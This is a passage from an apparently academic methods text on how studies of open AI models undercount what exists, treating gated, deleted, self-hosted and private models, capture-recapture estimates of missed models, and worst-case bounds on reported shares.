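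Even a complete list of public models has gaps, because owners can make a repository private or gate it, requiring users to give personal information before they can open it. Wu and colleagues' last filter should have removed gated and private repositories from their final 66,909 models, but it removed none. Popular gated models exist, including Meta's Llama, so either an earlier step had already excluded them or the check failed to detect them.

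A random sample of models from Hugging Face Hub consists mostly of models with no downloads. Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024), in *The AI Community Building the Future?*, found that over 70% of 348,181 models had none, while 1% of the models accounted for 99% of downloads. A random sample of 52 models would therefore include about 36 with no downloads. Such a sample suits a study of what people upload but is a poor guide to what they run, so some researchers sample popular and unpopular models separately.

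### Empty entries and missing labels

Some entries on Hugging Face contain no model. In *On the Suitability of Hugging Face Hub for Empirical Studies*, Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot examined the 636,072 public repositories on the site in October 2023, which included datasets and demo apps as well as models. They found that 67,341 (10.6%) held only a small settings file called .gitattributes. They don't break this figure down by type, so the share among models could be higher or lower.

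Wu and colleagues excluded empty entries with their 300 MiB minimum, which halved their list. Many of the entries they removed must have been real models. A model that stores each parameter in two bytes needs about 157 million parameters to reach 300 MiB, and small models have the most downloads. The rule probably also removed most adapters, which are small add-on files that change how a base model behaves. Wu and colleagues had the list of files in every repository, so checking for a weight file of any size would have been more accurate.

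Many models are also poorly documented. Laufer and colleagues found a model card for 67% of models, and half of the cards had fewer than about 240 words. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 159,000 models, in which 14% disclosed their training data and 32% specified a licence. Nearly half of the models on the site in June 2024 had no label for their task, so a researcher who selects language models by that label misses many of them without noticing.

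Missing labels can change a headline figure as much as missing models can. According to Laufer and colleagues, the permissive licences Apache 2.0 and MIT make up over 60% of the licences that developers report. If only 32% of models reported a licence, as in the older analysis, about 19% of all models would be known to have one of these two. A paper could give either figure as the share of open models with a permissive licence, but 60% is right only if models without a stated licence resemble the others, and 19% only if none of them is permissive.

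Activity on the hub also means something different from activity on GitHub. Ait and colleagues found that 86% of hub repositories at least six months old had a month of activity or less. Most developers apparently upload a finished model and leave it there. Counting these repositories as abandoned projects would be wrong in many cases, since the developers may be working on the code elsewhere.

### Counting models or counting families

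Many of the models on Hugging Face are derivatives of other models. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives when Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot of the site. Of the 18 made directly from it, 5 were fine-tunes, which had been trained further on additional data, and 13 were quantised copies. Two of the fine-tunes had derivatives of their own, and the family spanned five generations.

Suppose a site holds a family of 147 models, all under the same restrictive licence, and four unrelated models, all under a free licence. Counting models, 4 out of 151 have a free licence, which is less than 3%. Counting each unrelated model as its own family, 4 out of 5 families do, or 80%. The first figure is the chance that a model picked at random from the site has a free licence, while the second is how often the developers of original models choose one. Readers can't tell which of these a percentage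 measures unless the paper says whether it counted models or families.

Laufer and colleagues found that the licences of derivative models drift from restrictive or commercial terms towards permissive and copyleft ones (copyleft licences require anyone who distributes a changed version to keep it free), sometimes in violation of the original model's terms. They also found that derivatives tend to support only English, even when the original was multilingual. A count of all models therefore probably shows a higher share of permissive licences and a lower share of multilingual models than a count of base models. Some of the permissive labels may also be invalid.

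Researchers also define model families differently. Laufer and colleagues define a family as a base model and every model derived from it. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025) define it as all the models whose developers manage them in one GitHub repository. If a hobbyist fine-tunes Granite and keeps the code in a separate repository, the new model belongs to IBM's family under the first definition and to the hobbyist's own family under the second. A merged model combines the weights of several others, so it can belong to several families at once.

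The labels that record a model's descent can be missing. A quantised copy whose uploader didn't name the base model looks like an original, so a filter that keeps only originals will let it through. Ait and colleagues noticed that the API sometimes omitted a link between two repositories that was shown on the web page. The text of model cards can fill some of these gaps. Podstawski (2026), in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, found that looking for the base model's name in the derivative's card worked almost as well as the best published method for tracing descent.

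Podstawski's main finding is that files about the same models are easy to mismatch when combined. HuggingBench, a public dataset built from a December 2024 crawl of 1.2 million models, can give the same item different numbers in different files. SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct is number 17166 in one file and 366541 in another, where 17166 is an unrelated demo app. In two of the dataset's four collections of background facts, none of the 25,080 items had matching numbers, so software that joined the files by number attached the facts to the wrong items or lost them. Each collection had passed 34 routine checks, such as whether names were unique, but comparing the files by name exposed the problem in seconds. Correcting it improved the results of some methods by up to 73%.

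### From the hub to the code

Liu and colleagues left out Hugging Face because most of its models have no accessible source code. Figures from a study by Ajibode and colleagues can be used to test that claim. They wanted language models with development activity on both GitHub and Hugging Face, so they took every model on Hugging Face on 10 June 2024 and looked for its code.

| Step | Models | GitHub repositories |
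|---|---|---|
| All models on Hugging Face | 726,094 | |
| Models with a task label | 388,444 | |
| Model card has a matching GitHub link | 32,149 | 3,702 |
| Text models only | 22,245 | 74% of the 3,702 |
| At least 10,000 downloads | 668 | 271 |
| Popular text models without a link, matched by hand | 236 more | 54 more |
| Final dataset | 904 | 325 |

Only 8% of the labelled models had a matching link. This is limited support for Liu and colleagues, because a model may have code even if its card has no link. Ajibode and colleagues' script accepted a GitHub address only if it contained the name of the model or its owner, so it missed code in repositories with other names. For the 971 text models with at least 10,000 downloads and no matching link, the researchers checked the owners' profiles and papers by hand and found repositories for 698 (72%).

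Of the 1,639 text models with at least 10,000 downloads, 1,366 (83%) had a GitHub repository, including 668 whose cards linked to one. Liu and colleagues' reason therefore doesn't hold for popular text models, although it may hold for the rest of the site. Ajibode and colleagues didn't search by hand for the code of the other 247,000 or so text models without a link, so the share of those with a GitHub repository is unknown.

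Liu and colleagues could also have found far more repositories through the model cards alone. The text models in the table link to about 2,700 repositories, about 50 times the 52 entries in their dataset. Many of those repositories may be unusable, since Ajibode and colleagues found one that contained only PDF files and another that contained only a dataset. But even if only a tenth were usable, the dataset would be about five times as large.

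Ajibode and colleagues justify their 10,000-download threshold with a check of 50 random models with GitHub links, in which the 11 models without training code all fell below the threshold. This is weak evidence, because only 3% of the linked text models reach 10,000 downloads, so a random sample of 50 would contain one or two. The 11 would probably all have fallen below the threshold even if downloads were unrelated to training code. Their hand search suggests that popularity is a poor guide to whether training code is available, because 462 of the 698 repositories they found for popular models lacked the training material the study needed. But these models' cards had no matching link, so they may be worse documented than other popular models.

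The two sites also differ in what they record about the same model. On average, a change on GitHub took about 16 days to show up on Hugging Face. In 39% of the families, activity on the two sites overlapped little, often because developers continued on one site after stopping on the other. The licence of one model in the Magicoder family changed on Hugging Face in March 2024, months before the latest change to its GitHub repository. Researchers who measure maintenance from GitHub alone will count some projects as inactive while developers are still updating the models on Hugging Face.

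Jiang, Yasmin and colleagues (2024), in *PeaTMOSS*, looked for software that uses models rather than for the code behind each model. They compiled 474 code patterns that load a model from Hugging Face or PyTorch Hub, searched GitHub projects for them, and analysed the matching files to rule out false matches, such as patterns in disabled code. They found 28,575 projects this way and could identify the models that 15,129 of them load. Those projects load 2,530 different models, out of the 281,638 in the dataset.

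These 2,530 models are less than 1% of the total, but they are only a minimum count of the models that software uses. Jiang and colleagues searched an index that covers only repositories with at least five stars, and they considered only Python code. They also couldn't identify the model in nearly half of the projects. Many of those programs probably choose it while running, for instance from a settings file. In *Exploring the Lifecycle and Maintenance Practices of Pre-Trained Models*, Koohjani and Costa (2025) plan to study this practice in detail.

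Further filters shrink such a dataset quickly. Of the roughly 15,000 projects with identified models, Koohjani and Costa kept only those with more than 200 stars, at least 10 contributors, at least 10 issues and at least 10 commits since the start of 2024. That left 790 projects, or about 5%. Their summary statistics cover 887 projects, some with as few as 133 stars, so the statistics seem to come from an earlier version of the selection. These filters are most likely to remove models that matter mainly to hobbyists or small companies.

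Popular models are more likely to have a linked GitHub repository. Jiang and colleagues used a language model to process the cards of models with more than 50 downloads a month. Their chart shows a GitHub repository for about 6,900 of 11,975 models (58%), though they write that the share is below half. Wu and colleagues also found more GitHub links on the pages of popular models. A dataset built from these links will therefore lean towards popular models, as would one built with a star filter.

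### Other hubs and code hosts

*Ecosystem of Large Language Models for Code* (2024) lists eight model hubs, including TensorFlow Hub, PyTorch Hub and NVIDIA's catalogue, and notes that only Hugging Face accepts models from any registered user. The others are much smaller. PeaTMOSS, for example, includes 362 models from PyTorch Hub and 281,276 from Hugging Face. Including PyTorch Hub could still matter to a study of older vision models, because 56% of its models analyse images and 28% work with audio, whereas 60% of those on Hugging Face work with text.

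The list of eight doesn't include ModelScope, a Chinese hub. Counts of Hugging Face models miss any model published only on ModelScope. Laufer and colleagues found that, among Hugging Face models with a stated language, over 75% support English and 4.4% support Chinese. The share of all open models that support Chinese is probably higher.

Code is also split between platforms. Gitee, founded in 2013, hosts open-source projects mainly for developers in China, according to *An Introduction to Software Ecosystems* (2023). Liu and colleagues would have missed a Chinese model whose code was only on Gitee. A researcher can get a rough idea of how much this matters by recording every link to code, on any site, in the cards of Chinese models on Hugging Face. Finding models that never appeared on Hugging Face requires a separate search of ModelScope and Gitee in Chinese.

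### Code on developers' own servers

Universities, companies and individuals can also run a code-hosting site on their own server, using free software such as GitLab Community Edition. GitHub's search doesn't cover these servers. *The penumbra of open source* (Trujillo, Hébert-Dufresne and Bagrow, 2021) found 59,596 of them using Shodan, a search engine that scans the internet for connected machines and records what each one returns. The study searched for text that appears on the front pages of three hosting programs.

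Trujillo and colleagues could not access any repositories on most of the servers. There were 44,863 with no public repositories, 11,677 that didn't respond, and 2,101 that required a login. Elsewhere they report that 13.4% allowed public access, which is higher than these counts allow, but on either figure the large majority had no accessible repositories. They collected 45,349 repositories from 1,558 servers. Shodan checks only the default page of each server, so the true number of such sites is higher.

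Trujillo and colleagues then checked how many of these projects were also on GitHub. Git, which records changes on all these sites, gives every commit a code computed from its contents and history, so two copies of a project share the code of their first commit. The researchers removed the 18% of non-empty repositories whose first commit was also on GitHub, although nearly a third of those had since gained code that wasn't on GitHub. Of the remaining 45,349, only 9% had a first commit in Software Heritage, a large archive. In 2021, a search of both GitHub and Software Heritage would therefore have missed about nine in ten of the self-hosted projects that weren't on GitHub.

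Trujillo and colleagues compared these self-hosted projects with 57,914 GitHub repositories from the same months. The self-hosted projects had longer histories and more people editing each file, with long pauses between bursts of work. They were more likely to have between 2 and 50 contributors, while GitHub had more one-person projects and more very large ones. Europe accounted for 73% of the self-hosted projects' users, compared with 27% of GitHub's. The odds of being self-hosted were 2.8 times as high for Python projects as for JavaScript projects, and 31 times as high for projects in TeX, which scientists use to write papers.

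Universities explain only part of this. On 15% of the servers, most email addresses were academic, and these servers held 37% of the repositories. But academic projects lasted about as long as the other self-hosted ones, so they don't explain the longer histories.

Trujillo and colleagues didn't separate out AI projects, and they collected their data before the boom in language models. Still, a dataset limited to GitHub probably has too few models from European universities and research institutes. Researchers can recover some of the missing models with little effort, because a laboratory that keeps its code on its own server may still put the weights on Hugging Face, and the model card may link to the code. Ajibode and colleagues' script looked only for GitHub links, so it would have counted such a model as having none.

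### Private projects

According to It's FOSS's *GitHub’s 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*, GitHub hosted 630 million repositories in 2025. Developers added 121 million repositories during the year, so the 420 million quoted earlier for the start of the year was probably already out of date. In 2025, 63% of repositories were public, but 81.5% of contributions went to private ones.

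Public projects received 1.12 billion contributions. If all these figures cover the same period, private projects received about 4.9 billion, and the average was roughly 21 contributions per private repository and 3 per public one. A study of public repositories would then cover most of the projects on GitHub but less than a fifth of the contributions.

GitHub's totals cover all software and don't show how many private projects involve AI models, or how those differ from public ones. A company may fix security holes faster than volunteers do because its customers demand it, or more slowly because outsiders can't see the code and report problems. To find out, a researcher would need access to private code from many companies, and the companies that agreed to share it might well be more careful than the rest. Comparing several public searches doesn't help, since none of them can find private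 projects.

Trujillo and colleagues point out that in 2019 GitHub stopped limiting the number of private repositories with fewer than four collaborators. Before then, some small teams may have published their code only because of the limit. If the number of small public AI projects grew more slowly after 2019, part of the reason could be that more teams were keeping their work private.

Some projects are partly private. Meta, for example, keeps Llama's training code private. Some developers do all their work in private and upload a copy at release, so the public repository has only a few commits, however much work went into the model. A study that measures effort or maintenance from the public commit history will underestimate both.

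### Deleted models and projects

Jiang and colleagues saved copies of 14,296 models, nearly all with more than 50 downloads a month, mostly in July and August 2023. By November, 2,321 of these models, about 16%, had become unavailable. People were using them, so neglect alone is unlikely to explain the loss. Owners may have deleted, renamed or restricted them, and a few owners with many models could account for much of the total, so the figure isn't a reliable yearly rate.

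Models that companies run on their own servers can vanish even sooner, because users never have a copy. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested fifteen such models between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, ten were gone, and the study could no longer be repeated as designed. A model with downloadable weights lasts as long as somebody keeps the files, so researchers have good reason to save the weights they analyse.

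The same researchers had earlier labelled models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu as inaccessible. They now think the most likely cause was their own program timing out. Both companies make models that write out their reasoning before answering, which takes longer. The researchers couldn't reproduce the failure, so this explanation is not certain. A collection program with the same flaw would leave out reasoning models in particular, many of which are Chinese, and its log would list them only as unavailable.

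Deletion biases later studies when the projects that disappear differ from those that stay. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in 2023 and maintain 300 of them. By 2026, 95% of the maintained models are still online, but only 60% of the others are. A researcher who collects the models in 2026 finds 705, of which 285 are maintained, and reports a maintained share of 40%, although the true share is 30%. The missing share is 0.295 and the gap between the included and missing models is 35 points, so the error formula gives an error of about 10 points.

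The bias can also create a false trend. If developers also maintained 30% of their 2025 models, and none of those models had disappeared yet, the same researcher would report 40% for 2023 and 30% for 2025 and conclude that maintenance is getting worse.

Minimum-age filters add to the problem. Wu and colleagues' six-month minimum is sensible for a study of popularity, because new models have had little time to collect likes. But it excludes any model that its owner deleted within six months.

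Models can also drop out of a dataset while they are still on Hugging Face. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (Jones, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared the site's 1,000 most downloaded models at four points between June 2022 and April 2024. About half of the list changed each time, and 2,535 different models appeared on it overall. The equivalent lists for NPM, a site for JavaScript packages, contained only 1,127 different packages. The earlier Hugging Face lists came from datasets with different coverage, which may explain part of the turnover. Even so, two studies of "the top 1,000 models" done a year apart could cover quite different models.

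Researchers can measure deletion if they sample from a record that outlasts the projects. Trujillo and colleagues drew their GitHub sample from GH Archive's record of new repositories. When they tried to download the projects, some had been deleted or made private, so they drew one and a half times as many as they needed. This made the sample large enough, but it still included only projects that were public at the time of download. Reporting the failed downloads by creation date would have shown what share of each year's projects had disappeared.

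Ait and colleagues maintain HFCommunity, a database of public Hugging Face repositories, and publish dated copies of it. A researcher can compare two copies to see which models disappeared in between and check whether those models had fewer downloads or poorer documentation than the rest. The comparison gives a minimum for the number of deletions, because a model uploaded and deleted between the two dates appears in neither copy.

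## Estimating how many models the searches missed

A researcher who has searched GitHub, followed citations and searched the web has three incomplete lists of models. The overlap between the lists gives some evidence of how many models all three searches missed. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the idea to Petersen's count of migrating fish in 1896 and Lincoln's count of waterfowl in 1930, and apply it to literature searches.

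### The formula for two lists

Suppose a GitHub search finds n1 models, a citation search finds n2, and m models are on both lists. (In this section m is the overlap, not the missing share from the error formula.) If the GitHub search finds the same share of the citation list as of all models, then m / n2 = n1 / N, where N is the unknown total. Rearranging gives the Lincoln-Petersen formula:

N = n1 × n2 / m

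In a hypothetical case, a GitHub search finds 60 models and a citation search finds 45, with 30 on both lists. The GitHub search found 30 of the 45 citation models, or two-thirds, so its 60 models are probably about two-thirds of all models, and the total is about 90. The two lists contain 60 + 45 − 30 = 75 different models, so about 15 are on neither.

Chapman's correction from 1951 adjusts the formula for small numbers:

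N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

In the example, Chapman's correction gives 89.5, which is hardly different from the simple formula's result. The correction matters more when the overlap is small, and it still gives an estimate when the overlap is zero, where the simple formula would divide by zero. But no correction can make an estimate reliable when the overlap is tiny. Webster and Kemp discuss two epidemiological lists with 21 and 19 entries and only one in common. The simple formula gives 399, Chapman's gives 219, and Webster and Kemp's own method gives 438 with no definable margin of error.

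If the two searches found 60 and 45 models, with 30 in common, the usual variance formula gives a standard deviation of 6.4, so the total would be between about 77 and 102. Webster and Kemp argue that the usual formulas give figures that are too small when both searchers try to find everything. Their formula for the number of unseen models is (n1 − m + 1) × (n2 − m + 1) / m, which gives 16.5, with a standard deviation of 7.3. These margins cover only chance, and the assumptions behind the formula can cause much larger errors.

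### What can go wrong

| Assumption | How a search for AI models breaks it | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| At least one search gives every model the same chance | Famous models get onto every list | Too low |
| The searches are independent | The researcher finds repositories through links in papers already collected | Too low |
| The searches are independent | One search favours company models and the other academic ones | Too high |
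| The population stays the same between searches | Some models disappear and others appear | Too high |
| The researcher matches entries correctly | One model has different names on the two lists | Too high |
| Every entry belongs to the population | One list includes tutorials | Too high |

Matching errors have a large effect because the overlap is the smallest number in the formula. If the researcher fails to recognise 5 of the 30 shared models, the estimate rises from 90 to 108. These errors are easy to make because a paper may use a model's family name while the repository uses a version number. Researchers need to decide whether versions count separately before they compare the lists.

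False entries inflate the estimate. Adding 15 tutorials to the GitHub list, none of them on the citation list, raises the estimate to 75 × 45 / 30 = 112.5. The additions lower the list's precision to 80% and multiply the estimate by 1 / 0.8. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) derives the same relationship for the case where the other list is complete. It checks a two-list estimate against the known total from the full index of a large computer-checked proof.

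New releases alone cause little bias, because the formula then estimates the total at the date of the later search. If models also disappear between searches, the estimate is too high. Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections*, found that about 27% of the addresses on German university websites were replaced each year. If open models were replaced at that rate, two searches a year apart would give an estimate about 37% too high (1 / 0.73), so it is best to run all the searches within a few days.

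### When famous models are on every list

The most serious problem for AI models is that some are much easier to find than others. The same counts of 60, 45 and 30 could come from a population of 160 models, of which 40 are famous and 120 are obscure:

| | Famous | Obscure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that exist | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| Found by the GitHub search | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Found through citations | 30 | 15 | 45 |
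| On both lists | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| On neither list | 1 | 84 | 85 |
| Lincoln-Petersen estimate | 40 | 120 | 90 |

The searches are independent within each group, so the formula gives the right total for each. It fails when the groups are mixed because most of the overlap then consists of famous models, which makes both searches look more thorough than they are. The researcher would estimate that 15 models are missing when 85 are, a missing share of 17% instead of 53%. If included and missing models differ by 12 points, the researcher would expect an error of 2 points when the actual error is more than 6.

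Two lists can't show which of these populations is real, because both populations would produce the same counts. Webster and Kemp specifically warn that if some items are much harder to find than others, both searchers can miss nearly all of them and conclude that they have found almost everything.

Estimating the numbers of popular and unpopular models separately helps if the researcher can sort them, for instance by stars or downloads. But this leaves few matches between the searches among unpopular models, the group that matters most. If the table had one fewer match among unpopular models, their estimated number would rise from 120 to 180.

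### Three or more lists

A third list makes some of these problems visible. Suppose a web search of the same 160 models finds 32 of the famous ones and 12 of the obscure ones. The expected counts, rounded to whole models, are:

| Found by | Models |
|---|---|
| GitHub only | 21 |
| Citations only | 11 |
| Web only | 9 |
| GitHub and citations | 8 |
| GitHub and web | 9 |
| Citations and web | 4 |
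| All three | 22 |
| Total seen | 84 |

The two-list formula now gives estimated totals of 90 models from GitHub and citations, 85 from GitHub and the web, and 76 from citations and the web. The last estimate is impossible because the researcher has already found 84 models. So the researcher can tell that at least one of the formula's assumptions is wrong without knowing the true total.

Chao's lower bound allows for differences in how easy items are to find. It uses the number of models on exactly one list (f1) and on exactly two (f2). For t lists:

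N ≥ models seen + ((t − 1) / t) × f1² / (2 × f2)

Here f1 is 41 and f2 is 21, so the bound is 84 + 27 = 111. Models found only once are more like the missed models than famous models are, so many single finds imply many missed models. The result is a minimum because models that are almost impossible to find barely affect f1 or f2. It can still be too high if the searches differ greatly in reach or tend to find different models.

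Log-linear models deal with dependence between the searches. Such a model expresses the logarithm of each count in the table as a sum of terms, one for the reach of each search and, optionally, one for each pair of searches that tend to find the same models. It then predicts the missing count, which is the number of models on no list. Without any pair terms, the estimated total is 93. With all three pair terms, the prediction for the unseen models is:

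(all three × GitHub only × citations only × web only) / (GitHub and citations × GitHub and web × citations and web)

That is 22 × 21 × 11 × 9 / (8 × 9 × 4), or about 159 unseen models and a total of 243. The true total is 160, so this estimate is far too high, and the other statistical model's is far too low. The statistical model with pair terms assumes that the link between GitHub and citations is equally strong among AI models on and off the web list. In this population, the link is about twice as strong among those on the list. The researcher couldn't discover this from the data, because the seven terms fit the seven counts exactly and leave nothing to test the statistical model with.

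With three lists, a researcher should therefore report the range of estimates from different statistical models, because reporting only the best-looking one hides most of the uncertainty.

### How large is the web?

Researchers used the same approach to estimate the size of the web in the 1990s, and the famous-item problem led to a large underestimate. In December 1997, Lawrence and Giles sent 575 queries to six search engines. They estimated that search engines could index about 320 million pages, based on the overlap between the two largest engines, AltaVista and HotBot, and HotBot's reported index of 110 million pages.

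In *How Large Is the World Wide Web?*, Dobra and Fienberg (2004) reanalysed the data. The six engines had found 49,416 relevant pages, yet only 7 of the 15 possible pairs of engines gave a Lincoln-Petersen estimate above that number. The average estimate was 50,440, which would mean the engines had found nearly every relevant page. Dobra and Fienberg attributed the low estimates partly to pages with many incoming links being more likely to appear in every index.

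They replaced the formula with a Rasch model, originally a method for analysing test answers, in which each page has its own findability and each engine its own reach:

log(p / (1 − p)) = findability of the page + reach of the engine

where p is the chance that the engine has the page. This gave 184,160 relevant pages, nearly four times as many as the engines had found. Scaled up to the whole indexable web, the estimate was 788 million pages, about two and a half times Lawrence and Giles's figure. The scaling depends on HotBot's own report of its size. With a rival figure of 80 million pages for HotBot, one version of Dobra and Fienberg's estimate falls from 716 to 521 million.

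Khabsa and Giles (2014), in *The Number of Scholarly Documents on the Public Web*, compared lists of citing papers rather than the results of subject queries. They took 150 papers and collected everything that cited them in Google Scholar and Microsoft Academic Search. Microsoft's index had 41.8% of the citing papers in Google's. Dividing the 47.8 million or so English documents in Microsoft's index by that share gave a total of 114 million. They call this a lower bound, because a document in one index is more likely than average to be in the other.

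Only papers with fewer than 1,000 citations were chosen because Google Scholar shows no more than 1,000 results. *The Role of Google Scholar in Evidence Reviews* describes a search with 4,310 matches where this cap made it impossible to measure the overlap with another database. GitHub also caps its search results, which causes the same problem unless the researcher splits the search by date.

### Systematic reviews, software and AI incidents

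Medical researchers use capture-recapture to judge whether a literature search is complete enough to stop. Kastner, Straus and colleagues (2009) estimated 1,838 potentially relevant articles at the first screening, where four databases supplied 68% of the known articles. At the full-text stage they estimated 49, and the same databases supplied 81% of the known articles.

Estimates for broad searches can be very imprecise. In *Capture-mark-recapture as a tool for estimating the number of articles available*, Lane, Dykeman and Ferri studied a review of patient rounds in intensive care. For the initial database search, they estimated 28,839 articles, with a 95% interval from 12,393 to 70,990. They estimated that 48 articles belonged in the review, with an interval from 39 to 131, and the researchers had found 38 of them.

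What an estimate measures depends on what the two searchers did. In one of Webster and Kemp's examples, two people looked through the same 8,000 or so papers for relevant ones. One found 177 and the other 265, with 171 in common, which suggests that they overlooked about four. That figure measures reading mistakes, not papers missing from the 8,000. Two colleagues who check the same GitHub results can likewise estimate how many models they overlooked in them, but not how many the search failed to return.

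Eick and colleagues treated the defects that each inspector found in a software design as a capture and used the overlap to estimate how many defects remained. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) uses repeat visits over 14 days to estimate how many users or machines copy a single GitHub repository. Observed copiers were active on 1.29 days on average. If all copiers had the same daily chance of being active, the 14 days would have caught about 44% of them, and the paper estimates a total of 35,690. Frequent copiers are more likely to be observed, so the true number is probably higher.

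Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate of the number of open models or of AI incidents, which several databases track. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives 1,460 incidents for the AI Incident Database and 9,218 for the OECD's monitor. Matching their entries would be hard because the two define incidents slightly differently and either may treat several related events as one. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) points out that incident databases rely on media coverage, which overrepresents large English-speaking companies. An estimate from the overlap would therefore mostly describe incidents that journalists might cover. Estimates from lists of models that all depend on press attention would have the same limit.

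### Recall against a reference set

A simpler check is to measure a search's recall against a reference set, a list of relevant models compiled without that search. Dividing the number of models the search found by its recall gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, so a reference set of famous models causes the same error as before. In the 160-model example, the GitHub search's recall is 67% when measured against the citation list, but the search found only 37.5% of all models. Its recall was 90% for the famous models and 20% for the obscure ones, and reporting the two figures separately would have revealed the problem.

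Reviewers often weaken this check by using the reference set to design the search. For *Existing evidence on the impact of changes in marine ecosystem structure*, researchers chose 30 relevant articles and adjusted their search terms to find them. The final searches returned 29 of the 30 (96.7%), but recall for other relevant articles is probably lower. In *A global dataset of salmonid biomass in streams*, the search recovered every benchmark article, but all of them came from the researchers' own earlier search. Reviewers could avoid this problem by splitting a reference set of 80 models in half, using 40 to choose keywords and the other 40 to test them once.

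Existing lists of models are convenient but imperfect reference sets. Epoch AI's database held 3,545 models in June 2026, including 1,801 language models developed since 2018. A researcher would need to remove closed models and any others that the study's definition excludes. Because the database draws on highly cited papers, it is a fairer test of a GitHub search than of a citation search. The twelve models that the Open Source Initiative examined are too few and too well known to test either search well.

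A random draw from Hugging Face's full list is better because it gives every public model on the site the same chance of selection, which satisfies the most important assumption. Paris and colleagues show that comparing a collection with a uniform random sample reveals the collection's coverage, however biased the collection is. The researcher checks each drawn model by hand against the study's definition, then counts how many of the qualifying models the searches found.

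In the data from Ajibode and colleagues, only 8% of models with a task label had a matching GitHub link, so finding 100 of them would take about 1,200 random draws. A study of widely used models should sample popular models separately. At a recall of 75%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way with 100 reference models and about 13 with 40. The result covers only models on Hugging Face, so models published elsewhere need a separate check.

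### Models that no search could find

Capture-recapture estimates the number of models that the searches missed but could have found. Adding 1,000 private models to the 160 in the example would not change the counts, because no search can find them. The two-list estimate would still be 90, and even a perfect method would give 160. Dobra and Fienberg's estimate for the web likewise excludes pages that require a login.

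The two-list formula accounts for models that have no paper if the GitHub search is equally likely to find models with and without one, but it leaves out all public models that have neither a paper nor a repository. A report of the result should therefore name the population, for instance "open models with a public GitHub repository", and not refer to all open models.

### Recording which search found each model

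Liu and colleagues did not publish enough information for anyone to estimate how many models their 52-model study missed. They report that the last Google search added seven models, but not how many of the other 45 it found again. They also don't say which models came from the GitHub search and which from the follow-up search on Google. If the last search found m of the 45 again, the two-list estimate would be 45 × (7 + m) / m:

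| Models found again (m) | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 52 | 0 |
| 35 | 54 | 2 |
| 7 | 90 | 38 |
| 1 | 360 | 308 |

Any of these is compatible with the published figures. Even the true value of m would probably give too low an estimate, because that Google search targeted well-known models, which the literature review was also more likely to include.

To make the check possible, researchers need to run every search in full and record every model it returns, including those they already have. The dataset can have a row for each model and a column for each search, with a 1 if the search found the model and a 0 if not. Each row needs a stable identifier, such as the repository address. Searches that build on earlier ones, such as following links from known repositories, should have their own columns so that readers can exclude them from estimates that assume the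 searches are independent.

Recording one source for each model isn't enough to estimate how many the searches missed. Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin published the source of all 139 repositories in their collection, but the counts for each source add up to exactly 139. Any repository that appeared in both a curated list and a paper was therefore counted only once, and the overlap can't be recovered from the totals.

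## Bounding a result when part of the population is unseen

Researchers who have estimated how many models their searches missed still don't know what those models are like. The margin of error often published with a percentage covers only random sampling error. To allow for unseen models, a researcher can calculate the lowest and highest values the result could take, or how different from the observed models the unseen ones would have to be to overturn a conclusion.

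### What the margin of error covers

If a researcher draws n items at random and a share p of them has some trait, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The 1.96 comes from the normal curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. Rearranging gives the sample size for a chosen margin:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

Because the researcher doesn't know p beforehand, they use 0.5, which gives the largest n. For a margin of 5 points, n is 3.8416 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 384.2, which rounds up to 385. This is probably why Yang and colleagues read 384 issues in their study of questions about AI repositories.

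The formula doesn't include the size of the population, but a short list needs a smaller sample. For a list of L items, the researcher divides the formula's result, n, by 1 + (n − 1) / L. Morovati and colleagues sampled from 8,057 bug-related issues and pull requests, so the correction reduces n from 384.2 to 367. They drew 386 because they rounded up separately for each repository.

The team's 5-point margin of error covers only the sampling of 367 items from 8,057. Those 8,057 were the closed issues and merged pull requests, out of 44,342, whose titles or tags contained words such as "bug" or "fix". All 44,342 came from the 40 repositories that had passed the team's filters. The margin does not account for bugs described in other words or for AI systems outside those repositories.

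The margin of error also isn't the same for every percentage in the study. Only 228 of the 386 items were real bugs, and 47.8% of those concerned AI components. The margin for that figure is about 6.5 points. For percentages of the 109 AI bugs alone, it can reach 9.4 points.

### Worst-case bounds

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) begins with what a researcher can conclude from the data without assuming anything about the missing items.

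Let c be the coverage, p the share with the trait among the models found, and u the share among the unseen ones. The true share is c × p + (1 − c) × u, the same weighted average as in the error formula. The researcher doesn't know u, but it can't be below 0 or above 1. Putting in those two values gives the worst-case bounds:

c × p ≤ true share ≤ c × p + (1 − c)

The distance between the bounds is always 1 − c, the share of models missing from the list. If the list covers 70% of the population, the bounds are 30 percentage points apart, whatever the observed share.

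Liu and colleagues found merged vulnerability fixes in 9 of their 52 models, or 17.3%. If the population were 104 models, their sample would cover 50% of it. If none of the 52 unseen models had fixes, the true share would be 9 out of 104, or 8.7%. If all of them did, it would be 61 out of 104, or 58.7%. Nobody knows the size of the population, so the table also uses three of the totals that the overlap method gave for different assumed numbers of models found twice.

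| Population | Coverage | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 96% | 16.7% | 20.4% |
| 90 | 58% | 10.0% | 52.2% |
| 104 | 50% | 8.7% | 58.7% |
| 360 | 14% | 2.5% | 88.1% |

A researcher who is unsure of the population's size should report the bounds for the largest plausible size, since they contain the bounds for every smaller size.

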